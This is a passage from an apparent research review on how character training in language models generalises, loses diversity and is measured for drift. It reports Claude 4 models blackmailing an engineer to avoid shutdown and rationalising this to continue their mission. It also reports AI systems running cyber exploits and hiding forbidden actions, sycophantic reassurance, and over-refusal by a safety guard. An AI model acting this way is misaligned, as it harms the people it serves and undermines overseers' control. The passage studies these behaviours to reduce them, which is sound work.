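Developers often train a character first and then add a system prompt for a particular product. The researchers tested all nine pairings of training and prompt using the loving, sarcastic and misaligned constitutions. For each constitution, they measured how much the scores varied between trainings and between prompts. Training accounted for 95% of this combined variation in loving scores, 71% in sarcasm scores and 43% in misalignment scores.

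The loving character stayed much the same under all three prompts, even when the prompt pushed it towards bad behaviour, but a loving prompt removed most of the misaligned character's hostility. The researchers find this difference encouraging for safety. Their percentages measure it only roughly, because the calculation leaves out effects specific to one combination of training and prompt. The results also come from a single 7-billion-weight model that had already been through safety training.

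### From chat to email

All these tests use answers from chat-like settings. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, examines whether the characters persist when the same models work as agents. An agent receives a task and a list of tools, calls the tools one after another, and reads the results. In this test, the task ended with the model sending an email.

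The researchers ran the text of each email through the kind of classifier that Maiya and colleagues had used. They covered ten characters in all three models, leaving out the misaligned character because they couldn't access it. The macro-F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for each character, changed as follows.

| Text and training | Macro-F1, range across the three models |
|---|---|
| Chat answers, full training | 0.86–0.94 |
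| Emails, full training | 0.29–0.55 |
| Emails, distillation only | 0.18–0.26 |
| Emails, no character training | Near chance (about 0.09) |

The score measures how easily a classifier can tell which character wrote a text, not how well an email served its purpose or whether the model acted ethically. A low score may be desirable, since few people want a poetic assistant to write their business emails in verse. It would be more troubling if a loving or candid character lost its values along with its style, but the classifier can't distinguish a loss of values from a loss of style.

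Part of the fall could also come from the classifier, which was trained on chat answers and might do badly on any email. In reply to a reader, the post's author tested the model again, having it draft the email without the tools and other agent instructions. Most of the gap came from the agent set-up, and a smaller part from the email format. The post presents its chat scores as a reproduction of earlier ones, but this is only approximately true because the earlier scores come from the "Tell me more" test. This doesn't affect the comparison between chat and email, because the researchers measured both themselves.

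### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Anthropic had met a more serious version of this problem. In tests where a model works as an agent and faces an ethical dilemma, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had been chat without tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this.

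The researchers began with training data that closely resembled the tests. Claude wrote thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the researchers kept only the answers in which the AI declined to act unethically. They then had Claude write better answers with a system prompt that encouraged careful ethical thinking, and removed that prompt before training. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

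| Additional training data | Amount (tokens, or word fragments) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, AI declines and discusses its ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More scenarios with ethical discussion | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the examples in the second row barely helped, even though the AI behaves well in all of them. Training on answers that explained the choice worked far better. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of scenarios and used 1/28 as much text, although it contained no tools and the AI in it had no decision of its own to make.

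Advice was not enough by itself, however. To produce the data, Claude wrote each answer, then reread it alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote it to fit better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewrite but kept the subject and format of the conversations the same, the misalignment rate was 19%, close to where it had started.

The model's written reasoning also changed. Before training, a model that resorted to blackmail might call it "an ethical gray area" and go ahead because being switched off would end its mission. After training on the advice data, one model listed five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and accepted that the company had a right to replace it.

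The researchers also used an automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour to check whether each improvement extended beyond these dilemmas. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on scenarios like the tests did not improve these wider results. Such training is risky because it removes the misbehaviour that the tests would detect but leaves much of the misbehaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

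### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 treated the unfamiliar scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it by playing the sort of AI it knew from fiction. As evidence, they found that the model took misaligned actions more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. To change what the model expects of AI characters, they trained it on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was designed to resemble the tests, and many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated what the character thought and why. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

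Documents taught the model the facts in the constitution better than chats containing the same information. The researchers suggest that the model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat about the assistant's values may teach it that it tends to make up answers on the subject. Anthropic has also reported that teaching a model its written specification makes later alignment training generalise better.

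In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and the scores continued to improve. The researchers also tried a simpler change, adding descriptions of tools to chat-based safety training. The model then improved faster on the agent tests, although the tools were of no use in any of the conversations. The email experiment also suggests that training on chats can carry over to other settings, since its characters had learned only from chats.

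### Why some training carries over and some doesn't

Seven months after these results, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

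The two accounts are compatible. Lindsey describes what often happens, while Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their data and highlighted the ones that transferred best. Several of their other attempts fit Lindsey's description, including the scenarios that lowered the rate only to 15% and the advice without the final rewrite. Even their successful models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully adopted the character. Kutasov and colleagues say their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere, and they do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

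These experiments also test different kinds of generalisation. The sarcastic Qwen's training spread very easily to other values within written answers to dilemmas. The email experiment changes the setting and measures whether a recognisable manner survives. Anthropic's tests also change the setting, but measure whether the model chooses a harmful action. A reason for refusing blackmail applies equally well in a chat and in an office where the model has tools, whereas a joking tone suits only some settings. A character's values might well transfer further than its manner, though nobody has yet measured both in the same model.

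Richer descriptions of a character seem to help in both lines of work. In the email test, models that had written about themselves were easier to recognise than models that had only learned to imitate the teacher. Anthropic's stories and documents also describe to the model who the assistant is and why it acts as it does.

The effects of this training also depend on the starting model. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the training improved behaviour in subjects it had not covered, raised scores on separate alignment tests and made the model harder to prompt into bad personas. The same approach worked much less well on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough to teach those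 models much, and that newer models have less room to improve.

A reader of the LessWrong post proposed using the email test on Anthropic's methods to compare the two approaches directly. The author called this the natural next step, but was unsure how well the methods would work on models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

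## Loss of variety in what models say and whom they can play

Developers use character training to make an assistant recognisable across conversations, but post-training can remove variety that users need. A model may give fewer distinct answers to the same prompt, such as comparing time to a river almost whenever someone asks for a metaphor. It may use the same manner everywhere, comforting a user who bullies a colleague just as it comforts one who is grieving. Or it may lose some of its ability to portray different characters, so that a tour guide and a gang enforcer both completely agree or completely disagree with everything. The evidence that training causes these losses is stronger for some than for others.

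### Fewer distinct answers to one prompt

The metaphor example comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which reported that answers from 25 models formed just two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using 15 newer models and 50 answers from each. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, slightly less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and 33 other comparisons were rarer. So the answers were heavily concentrated, but on one idea rather than two. Time was among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried.

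People's answers might be no more varied, since the comparison goes back to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from paid online participants, but suspected that language models had written most of them, so they left the answers out.

Researchers can measure loss of variety without human answers by comparing a model before and after post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) made this comparison for three lines of the open model Olmo 3. The Think line learned from reasoning written by two teacher models, and the Instruct line learned from a broad mix of sources. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, in that order. The RL-Zero line went straight to reinforcement learning.

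The researchers sampled repeated answers on 15 tasks and used four measures of diversity. One of them, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct answers a set contains. For $n$ answers, let $K$ be the table of similarities between them, with 1 for identical answers, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which add up to 1. The score is

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

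Sixteen identical answers score 1 and sixteen completely different ones score 16. Two answers with a similarity of 0.9 count as about 1.2 answers.

On average, the base model's answers were the most varied, followed by RL-Zero's and then the two finished models'. Think lost most of its variety of meaning during supervised fine-tuning, while preference training had a larger effect on Instruct. Since both lines used the same sequence of methods, the methods alone can't explain the difference. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the data. A student that imitates two related teachers learns their narrow range of writing. Preference training then had little variety left to remove, because it acts on differences between good and bad answers, and Think's answers were already alike.

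Other work suggests that data matters. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that models gave less varied answers the more closely they fitted their post-training data. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning can even leave a model's answers too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

In the Olmo 3 comparison, however, the data seemed to affect when and how sharply variety fell more than how much remained at the end. On most tasks with checkable answers, the correct answers from both Think and Instruct amounted to only 1.3 to 1.6 distinct answers. Karouzos and colleagues think raising this final level would require a different training objective. Their evidence for the role of data comes from comparing two existing recipes, not from varying the data while holding everything else fixed.

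Some of the variety in the base model's answers came from being wrong in different ways, so losing it did no harm. The researchers therefore measured diversity again among correct answers only.

| Task | Share of the lost diversity that was also missing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Programming, MBPP test | 38% |
| Programming, HumanEval test | Under 10% |

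On school mathematics, the base model was right in 56% of attempts and Think in 93%. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's result by 24% and Think's by only 0.4%, because Think's answers were nearly all the same. Few users would prefer the base model for its variety here, since Think is right much more often.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made while a model runs can't solve the loss of variety by themselves. They found that switching off Think's written reasoning made it less accurate on hard tasks without making its answers more varied. Changing the prompt can do more. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly,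 so the prompts may mainly have made models use their rarer ideas more often.

### One manner for every problem

A model can vary its wording and still approach every user in the same way. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared replies by GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 1,280 personal situations from Reddit with a top-rated human reply to each. The situations covered 14 contexts, including depression, personal finance and infidelity.

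An LLM judge scored each reply on two scales. One runs from confronting to soothing, and the other measures whether the reply acknowledges the facts and supports the user's ability to make their own choices. Together the scores place the reply in one of five "advisory personas", which describe the approach of a single reply rather than a lasting character.

| Advisory persona | Approach |
|---|---|
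| Healer | Comforts the user and helps them understand and decide |
| Stoic | Challenges the user constructively |
| Technician | Gives neutral, practical help |
| Enabler | Comforts by agreeing blindly or offering hollow reassurance |
| Doomer | Criticises without offering a way forward |

The models mostly chose the Healer. Three judges disagreed about how often, as their figures for the share of Healer replies show.

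| Replies by | GPT-5.4-nano as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge | Qwen3.5 27B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.2% | 13.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.8% | 78.8% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 63.4% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.3% | 55.4% | 65.4% |

The finding that models almost always reassure depends on the first judge, whose scores on the second scale exactly matched one researcher's only 47% of the time. But every judge's scores showed that the models reassured more than people did and used a narrower range of approaches. People also adapted to the context. By the first judge's count, 26% of human replies about domestic violence were something other than Healer, compared with 93% of human replies to posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. For GPT-5.1, the share was at most 1.1% in every context.

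Kumar and colleagues tracked the habit across the training stages of Olmo 3 Instruct. The Healer share rose from 26.9% in the base model to 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 74.0% in the finished model. Ratings from all three judges showed such a rise, but only one judge's ratings showed a narrower overall range of approaches. Post-training clearly made this model more reassuring, but it is uncertain whether it also made the model less varied. The base model had often been an Enabler, and replacing one dominant approach with another need not reduce variety.

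Training the finished model on human advice raised its range to the human level, but the new variety was often bad. When people had challenged the poster constructively, 57% to 68% of the retrained models' replies were Doomer. When people had given constructive support, 27% to 31% were Enabler, up from 12.5% before this training.

One poster said he takes fatty food away from his wife, who had her gallbladder removed, and asked whether he was wrong. The original model called his concern "commendable". After training on human replies, the model told him he was in the wrong and added, "You need to work on your attitude." Neither reply helped him much. In a blinded study, 178 people experienced in giving advice ranked the models trained on human replies above the original only about a quarter of the time, even when asked which reply would help more in the long run.

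A better method separated the approach from the wording. The original model wrote several replies to each situation, half of them guided by a reconstruction of the reasoning behind the human reply. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the reply closest in approach to the human one, then used reinforcement learning to reward good advice. The resulting model told the husband that removing his wife's food could easily become overstepping, and suggested supporting her without controlling her.

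This model challenged users in 51% of the cases that called for it, about as often as the imitating models. It challenged them needlessly in 6.4% of the other cases, roughly half the imitating models' rate. In a second study, 159 people ranked it above the original 56.3% of the time for long-term help and 49.5% for immediate appeal. They also rated its advice slightly more likely to do harm, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, although LLM judges had predicted less harm. No one followed up with the people who had asked for advice.

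The original model may have had much of the information it needed to challenge users but lacked the habit of doing so. A simple classifier that read the model's activations before it replied identified 75% of the situations that called for a Stoic reply, but the model gave such a reply in only 5% of them. Steering the model against sycophancy raised the rate of justified challenges only from 16% to 20%, while steering it with a direction made from examples of constructive challenge raised the rate to 39%.

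### Cruder characters after harmful fine-tuning

Costa and Vicente used questionnaires to test whether a model can still play other people after harmful fine-tuning. In one prompt, they told the model to answer as a senior tour guide specialising in Himalayan flora and to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly that person agrees that all children need to learn respect for authority.

Fine-tuning on insecure code pushed such answers to the ends of the scale. In GPT-4o, it raised the share of 0s and 5s from 19% to 73%, although fine-tuning on secure code also raised it to 48%. The difference between the two kinds of training was clearer on a personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, where the share of extreme answers rose from 30% to 60% after insecure code but was 27% after secure code.

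"Persona-model collapse" suggests that all the characters become alike, but their average answers actually moved further apart. Costa and Vicente measure this with susceptibility, $S$. If $\mu_{pq}$ is persona $p$'s average answer to question $q$, and there are $N$ questions, then

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} \operatorname{sd}_p(\mu_{pq})$$

where $\operatorname{sd}_p$ is the standard deviation across personas. Suppose three characters first average 2, 3 and 4 on a question, and after fine-tuning average 0, 5 and 5. The standard deviation rises from 0.8 to 2.4, but nobody holds a moderate view any more and two of the characters have become indistinguishable. After insecure code, $S$ rose by 70% on average across four models. On GPT-4o's personality questionnaire it rose by 88%, and by only 1% after secure code.

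Answers to repeated questions also became less stable after both kinds of fine-tuning, and the changes tended to be larger after training on insecure code. After training on secure code, about two thirds of the answers that varied changed by one point. After training on insecure code, 49% to 74% of them, depending on the model, changed by two points or more. A general loss of ability is an unlikely cause, because the models showed no clear decline on a knowledge test, and all three versions of GPT-4o answered perfectly on a task that required only looking up a number and replying in the same format.

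Costa and Vicente asked the models the moral questions without any role, to check whether the results could be explained by a darker default Assistant alone, with the other characters intact. Most models trained on insecure code still rated care and fairness highly, and rated loyalty, authority and purity higher than before. When the original models played eight toxic characters, including a vindictive gossip columnist and a corrupt gang enforcer, they gave care and fairness low ratings, and none of these characters matched the fine-tuned models. This is limited evidence against a darker default, because a deceptive villain might also endorse kindness on a questionnaire.

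A second test used activations from Qwen3-235B on 1,000 persona prompts. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance between personas along direction $i$, the participation ratio

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

estimates how many directions distinguish the personas. Variances of 5 and 5 give 2, while 9 and 1 give 1.2. Moving every persona equally far in a dark direction would leave the ratio unchanged. In the last layer, insecure code reduced it by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than secure code did. This is some evidence of a poorer repertoire. However, the difference averaged only half a point across all 94 layers, there was one training run of each kind, and an uneven shift towards darkness could also lower the ratio.

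Models can caricature people without any harmful training. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 detailed personas and compared their questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 people. When Qwen3-32B played the personas, those assigned high and low levels of a trait differed by nearly 14 standard deviations on average. Psychologists would call a difference of 2 huge. Fine-tuning Llama on literary characters made it choose the middle option for 84% of personality questions, but the same model used the widest range of answers on moral questions. A model that gives a narrow range of answers on one test may not do so on another. All these models had been through post-training, so Xiao and colleagues can't show whether ordinary post-training caused the caricatures.

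### When evenness is worth having

How much variety a user wants depends on the request. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many. A mathematics problem may allow several methods but only one result, and a request for a riddle should not always produce the same one.

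Consistent answers to factual questions are useful only if the usual answer is right. On a test of common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most common of 16 answers made every model less accurate, because the answers tended to repeat the misconception.

The strongest argument for less varied replies is safety. Kumar and colleagues' test posts included 64 whose writers might have been at risk. An LLM judge found that the original Olmo model recognised the danger in 77% of these posts, the human replies in 45%, and a model trained to imitate human replies in 31%. The human replies were more varied than the original model's, but many of them missed the danger.

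A model's advice should vary more between situations than between repeated answers to the same prompt. It should challenge the husband who takes away his wife's food in much the same way every time he asks, but it should not challenge a grieving user like this. A model can change its approach in this way and remain the same assistant, so deliberately limiting drift within a conversation need not make its advice uniform. Role-play characters should similarly differ from one another but each stay consistent. Training on insecure code made them less consistent and exaggerated their differences.

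In creative work, users want variety between samples too. Jain and colleagues had models first identify the kind of request, then ask for the matching kind of difference, such as a new plot for a story or a new method for a mathematics problem. This increased variety where users would want it and kept factual answers the same. On questions about values, a good diversity score can still mislead. Karouzos and colleagues note that a model's answers could remain varied overall while losing a particular viewpoint.

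## How changes to character are measured

Developers compare a model's scores before and after an edit to find out whether the edit changed its character. The scores may come from questionnaires, judged answers, forced choices, ability tests or long conversations. Any of these scores can change when the character hasn't, or stay the same when it has.

### Personality questionnaires

A personality questionnaire measures how a model describes itself. Models describe themselves consistently, but *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reported that their Big Five scores did not match their behaviour. One possible reason was that psychologists had designed the Big Five traits for people. Contreras (2026) tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless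 requests or adding unwanted disclaimers.

Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five stable traits, including guardedness and verbosity. Contreras also collected 2,500 answers to ordinary user requests. Three LLM judges rated all of these, and 151 people rated some. People's ratings agreed fairly well with the judges', with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' descriptions of themselves had a correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings. For guardedness, the correlation was −0.14, although people rated this trait more reliably than any other. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Only verbosity showed a moderate correlation, 0.40, and with 25 models even that could be chance.

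Questions about a specific task can predict a model's behaviour better than general personality questionnaires. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models what they intended to do in a task, such as a card game with risky choices, and then gave them the task in the same conversation. On three of the four tasks, intentions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, intentions no longer predicted sycophancy, which suggests that the models had mostly been staying consistent with what they had just written. Giving the models personas made their self-descriptions steadier but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions.

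Contreras compared different models, which does not rule out that an edit to one model could change both its self-description and its behaviour. A developer has to check both. Sun and colleagues' agreeableness scores show how far Llama's answers about itself could be changed, but they are weaker evidence of how it would treat a user.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge scores behaviour directly, but the score also depends on the judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had eight models choose the better of two answers. Even MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts on one test when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Asking the same judge several times helped little, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. The weakest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

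Judges can also respond to the wrong feature of an answer. In Contreras's data, the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. If an edit makes answers longer, judges could therefore report a larger change in character than people would notice.

It might seem that a judge's errors cancel when the same judge scores a model before and after an edit. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows when this fails. Suppose a share $\theta$ of a model's answers is sycophantic, and the judge catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest. The judge then reports a rate of

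$$p = \theta s + (1-\theta) f$$

If $s$ and $f$ stay the same, the reported change is $(s-f)$ times the true change, so it is too small but has the right sign. But if the edit also changes the model's tone, the judge may make more mistakes. The figures below are invented.

| | True rate | Caught ($s$) | Wrongly flagged ($f$) | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 40% | 90% | 10% | 42% |
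| After, judge equally accurate | 30% | 90% | 10% | 34% |
| After, friendlier tone misleads the judge | 30% | 90% | 30% | 48% |

In the last row, the edit worked, but the judge scored the edited model as worse. Fiedler found a real case of this kind of reversal on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model by having people label a sample of each model's answers. In the biology case, the best correction of this kind correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

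### Choices between options

Forced-choice questions avoid some of the problems of judging free text, because a program can count the model's picks. But a model with no preference must still pick an option. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more and also allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". These two answers made up 48% to 100% of responses, depending on the model.

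Mahajan and colleagues then compared these stated values with the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. How well the two matched depended heavily on which answers the models were allowed to give. For the largest Llama 3.1, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when both tests forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to rank values in the abstract, because this removed its weakest preferences. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

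The order of the options can also affect which one a model chooses. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) presented each choice in both orders to 30 models, and treated a choice that changed with the order as a response to the layout rather than a preference.

Averages can hide conflicting preferences. Suppose a model ranks honesty above kindness in half of its samples and kindness above honesty in the other half. The average looks like indifference, although every sample showed a preference. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, examined seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several rankings often explained their choices better than a single one. If the average changes after an edit, the model's rankings may have changed, or the model may only be using one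 of them more often.

### Ability tests and the drift tax

Ability tests can show that an edit damaged a model's knowledge or reasoning, but they seldom reveal changes in manner or values, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with their warm models. Refusal tests can similarly mislead if they measure one kind of error well and the opposite kind badly.

In *C-Instrument*, Zhang (2026) trained a safety guard, a small model that reads users' requests and labels them safe or unsafe. The original guard blocked too many harmless requests, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. Reinforcement learning reduced the rate of this error from 22.4% to 12.8% on XSTest, the main test, and barely changed the share of harmful requests that the guard missed. Tests on three independent sets of requests revealed a drawback that Zhang calls the drift tax.

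| Test | Harmless requests blocked, before and after | Harmful requests missed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 22.4% → 12.8% | 2.5% → 3.0% |
| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | 10.8% → 6.2% | 26.7% → 32.8% |
| WildGuardTest, plain requests | 11.4% → 4.3% | 12.8% → 15.5% |
| ToxicChat, real user traffic | 5.9% → 4.2% | 14.4% → 21.0% |

XSTest contains only 200 harmful requests, typically a few words long, and the guard already caught nearly all of them. The rise in the miss rate from 2.5% to 3.0% is one more missed request. The other tests were better able to show a loss.

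Averaging the two error rates helps separate better judgement from greater leniency. The average fell from 12.5% to 7.9% on XSTest, but rose from 10.2% to 12.6% on the real traffic. Much of the apparent improvement came from making the guard more permissive. This guard only classifies requests, so the result doesn't measure how a chat assistant's character changes. But a developer who trains an assistant to refuse less could easily mistake leniency for better judgement too.

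### Long conversations

Most tests score one answer to one message. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) calls this a poor proxy for long conversations, where small departures from a persona may become visible only after several turns. *TurnWise* (2026) likewise concludes that holding a conversation and answering single questions are distinct abilities. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, cited in Kaplan's work on drift (described below), tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

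Someone must write the user's side of the conversation in these tests. If another model plays the user, it reacts to the assistant, so two versions of an assistant soon face different conversations. Fixed messages keep the comparison fair but become unnatural once the answers diverge. *TurnWise* also found that weaker answers earlier in a conversation changed models' scores, though usually not their ranking. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites earlier research which found that telling groups of models to debate made their personas less stable.

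An average over all conversations can also hide movement in opposite directions. *The Assistant Axis* found that some writing conversations began far from the default persona and moved back towards it, while therapy and philosophy conversations usually drifted away from it. A developer should therefore report the score at each turn, separately for each kind of conversation.

### An instrument for detecting drift

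Even a well-chosen test needs an estimate of its error. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, borrows the checks a laboratory would use on a scale: whether it gives the same reading twice for the same object, whether it responds to a known weight, and how small a difference it can detect.

To get known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 answers to medical questions. Kaplan varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100% and kept the questions and the amount of training the same. The model trained on 0% harmful answers is the control, which was needed because training on correct medical advice alone made Qwen refuse 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests when its reasoning was off. Baines and colleagues' control adapter had also changed behaviours it was not meant to affect.

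One set of 30 questions tests self-interest, meaning whether a model declines options that would give it more resources or access than its task needs. Each question has six wordings, and every model answers each wording twice, which gives 12 answers per question. A second language model decides whether each answer is aligned. Kaplan then pairs the two models' results question by question. If $a_i$ is the share of aligned answers to question $i$, the drift is

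$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{edited}} - a_i^{\text{control}}\right)$$

If the control gives 12 aligned answers to a question and the edited model gives 9, that question contributes −25 points. Pairing the two models' results by question removes differences in question difficulty, which affect both models.

To calculate a 95% interval for the drift, Kaplan draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and recalculates the drift. The middle 95% of the results from 10,000 such draws form the interval. Kaplan draws whole questions rather than single answers because the answers to six wordings of one question aren't independent.

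The null test compares two sets of answers from the same model, so the true drift is zero. Over 40 such comparisons for self-interest, the average difference was 0.6 points, and a typical single difference was about 3 points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, which is the 5% expected by chance.

Kaplan also measured where the noise came from. The judging model gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored the same answers, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models answering differently each time. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better judge.

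This applies only to random error. A judge that makes the same mistake every time looks consistent, and the null test can't detect the mistake either, because both sets of answers come from one model. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when they are the same before and after a change. Fiedler's biology case shows that they can differ, so a developer should also check the judge against human labels for both the edited model and the control.

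### Showing that a change is small

How small a drift the test can reliably detect depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the measured drift. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors. A real drift of that size would give a statistically significant result 80% of the time. The minimum was 3.2 points for Qwen with reasoning on and 10.8 points for one comparison with Llama. Llama's answers varied more because it started at about 63% aligned, while Qwen started near 95%.

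A result that isn't statistically significant might mean that nothing changed or that the test was too weak to detect a change. To claim that a change is small, a developer first chooses a margin, such as 5 points in either direction, then tests whether the data rule out both a fall and a rise of at least that size. If each test uses the usual 5% significance level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the change to lie within the margin.

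| Comparison on self-interest | Drift (points) | 90% interval | Within ±5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful data and control | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | Yes |
| Llama: control and original | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | No |

Neither drift differs significantly from zero. For Qwen, the standard error is 3.2 / 2.8, or about 1.1 points. The measured drift is 3.8 points, or 3.3 standard errors, above the lower limit of −5, well over the 1.64 standard errors needed to pass the test. For Llama, the standard error is about 3.9 points, and the measured drift is only 0.7 standard errors above the limit. The Llama result is compatible with both no change and a fall of more than 8 points.

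The claim about Qwen has two weaknesses. Kaplan used 5 points as a rough threshold when planning the experiments, but did not fix it as the margin before measuring. The two Qwen models also ran on different servers, and readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The interval does not account for this variation, and an extra 3 points would move its lower end below −5.

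The claim also applies only to Qwen with written reasoning switched on. When Kaplan switched it off, the same weights gave a drift of −30.4 points. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how Qwen answers without it, or reasoning may allow Qwen's earlier safety training to take effect. A company could test the model with reasoning on, switch it off to save money and release an assistant that behaves much worse than the one it tested.

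Activations showed a change earlier than behaviour did. When 75% of the training data was harmful, Qwen's activations moved 71% as far along a power-seeking direction as they did when all of it was. But training on correct advice also moved them along this direction, without making the model more self-interested, and this shift was about twice as large as the extra shift from harmful content. Activation measurements therefore need a control as much as behavioural ones do.

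A single overall score can hide drift in individual dimensions. In a preliminary run over seven dimensions, the model trained entirely on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower overall than the original, which was within the noise, but its score on self-interest alone had fallen by about 18 points.

### Finding rare behaviours

Many rates in studies of emergent misalignment are below 1%, where small changes are very hard to measure. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Repeated answers to the same eight questions aren't independent, however many the researchers collect.

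In August 2025, Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposed a way to make such behaviours appear in fewer samples. Before choosing each word, a model gives every possible word a score, called a logit. Model diff amplification compares the logits $z$ from before and after some training and exaggerates the difference:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

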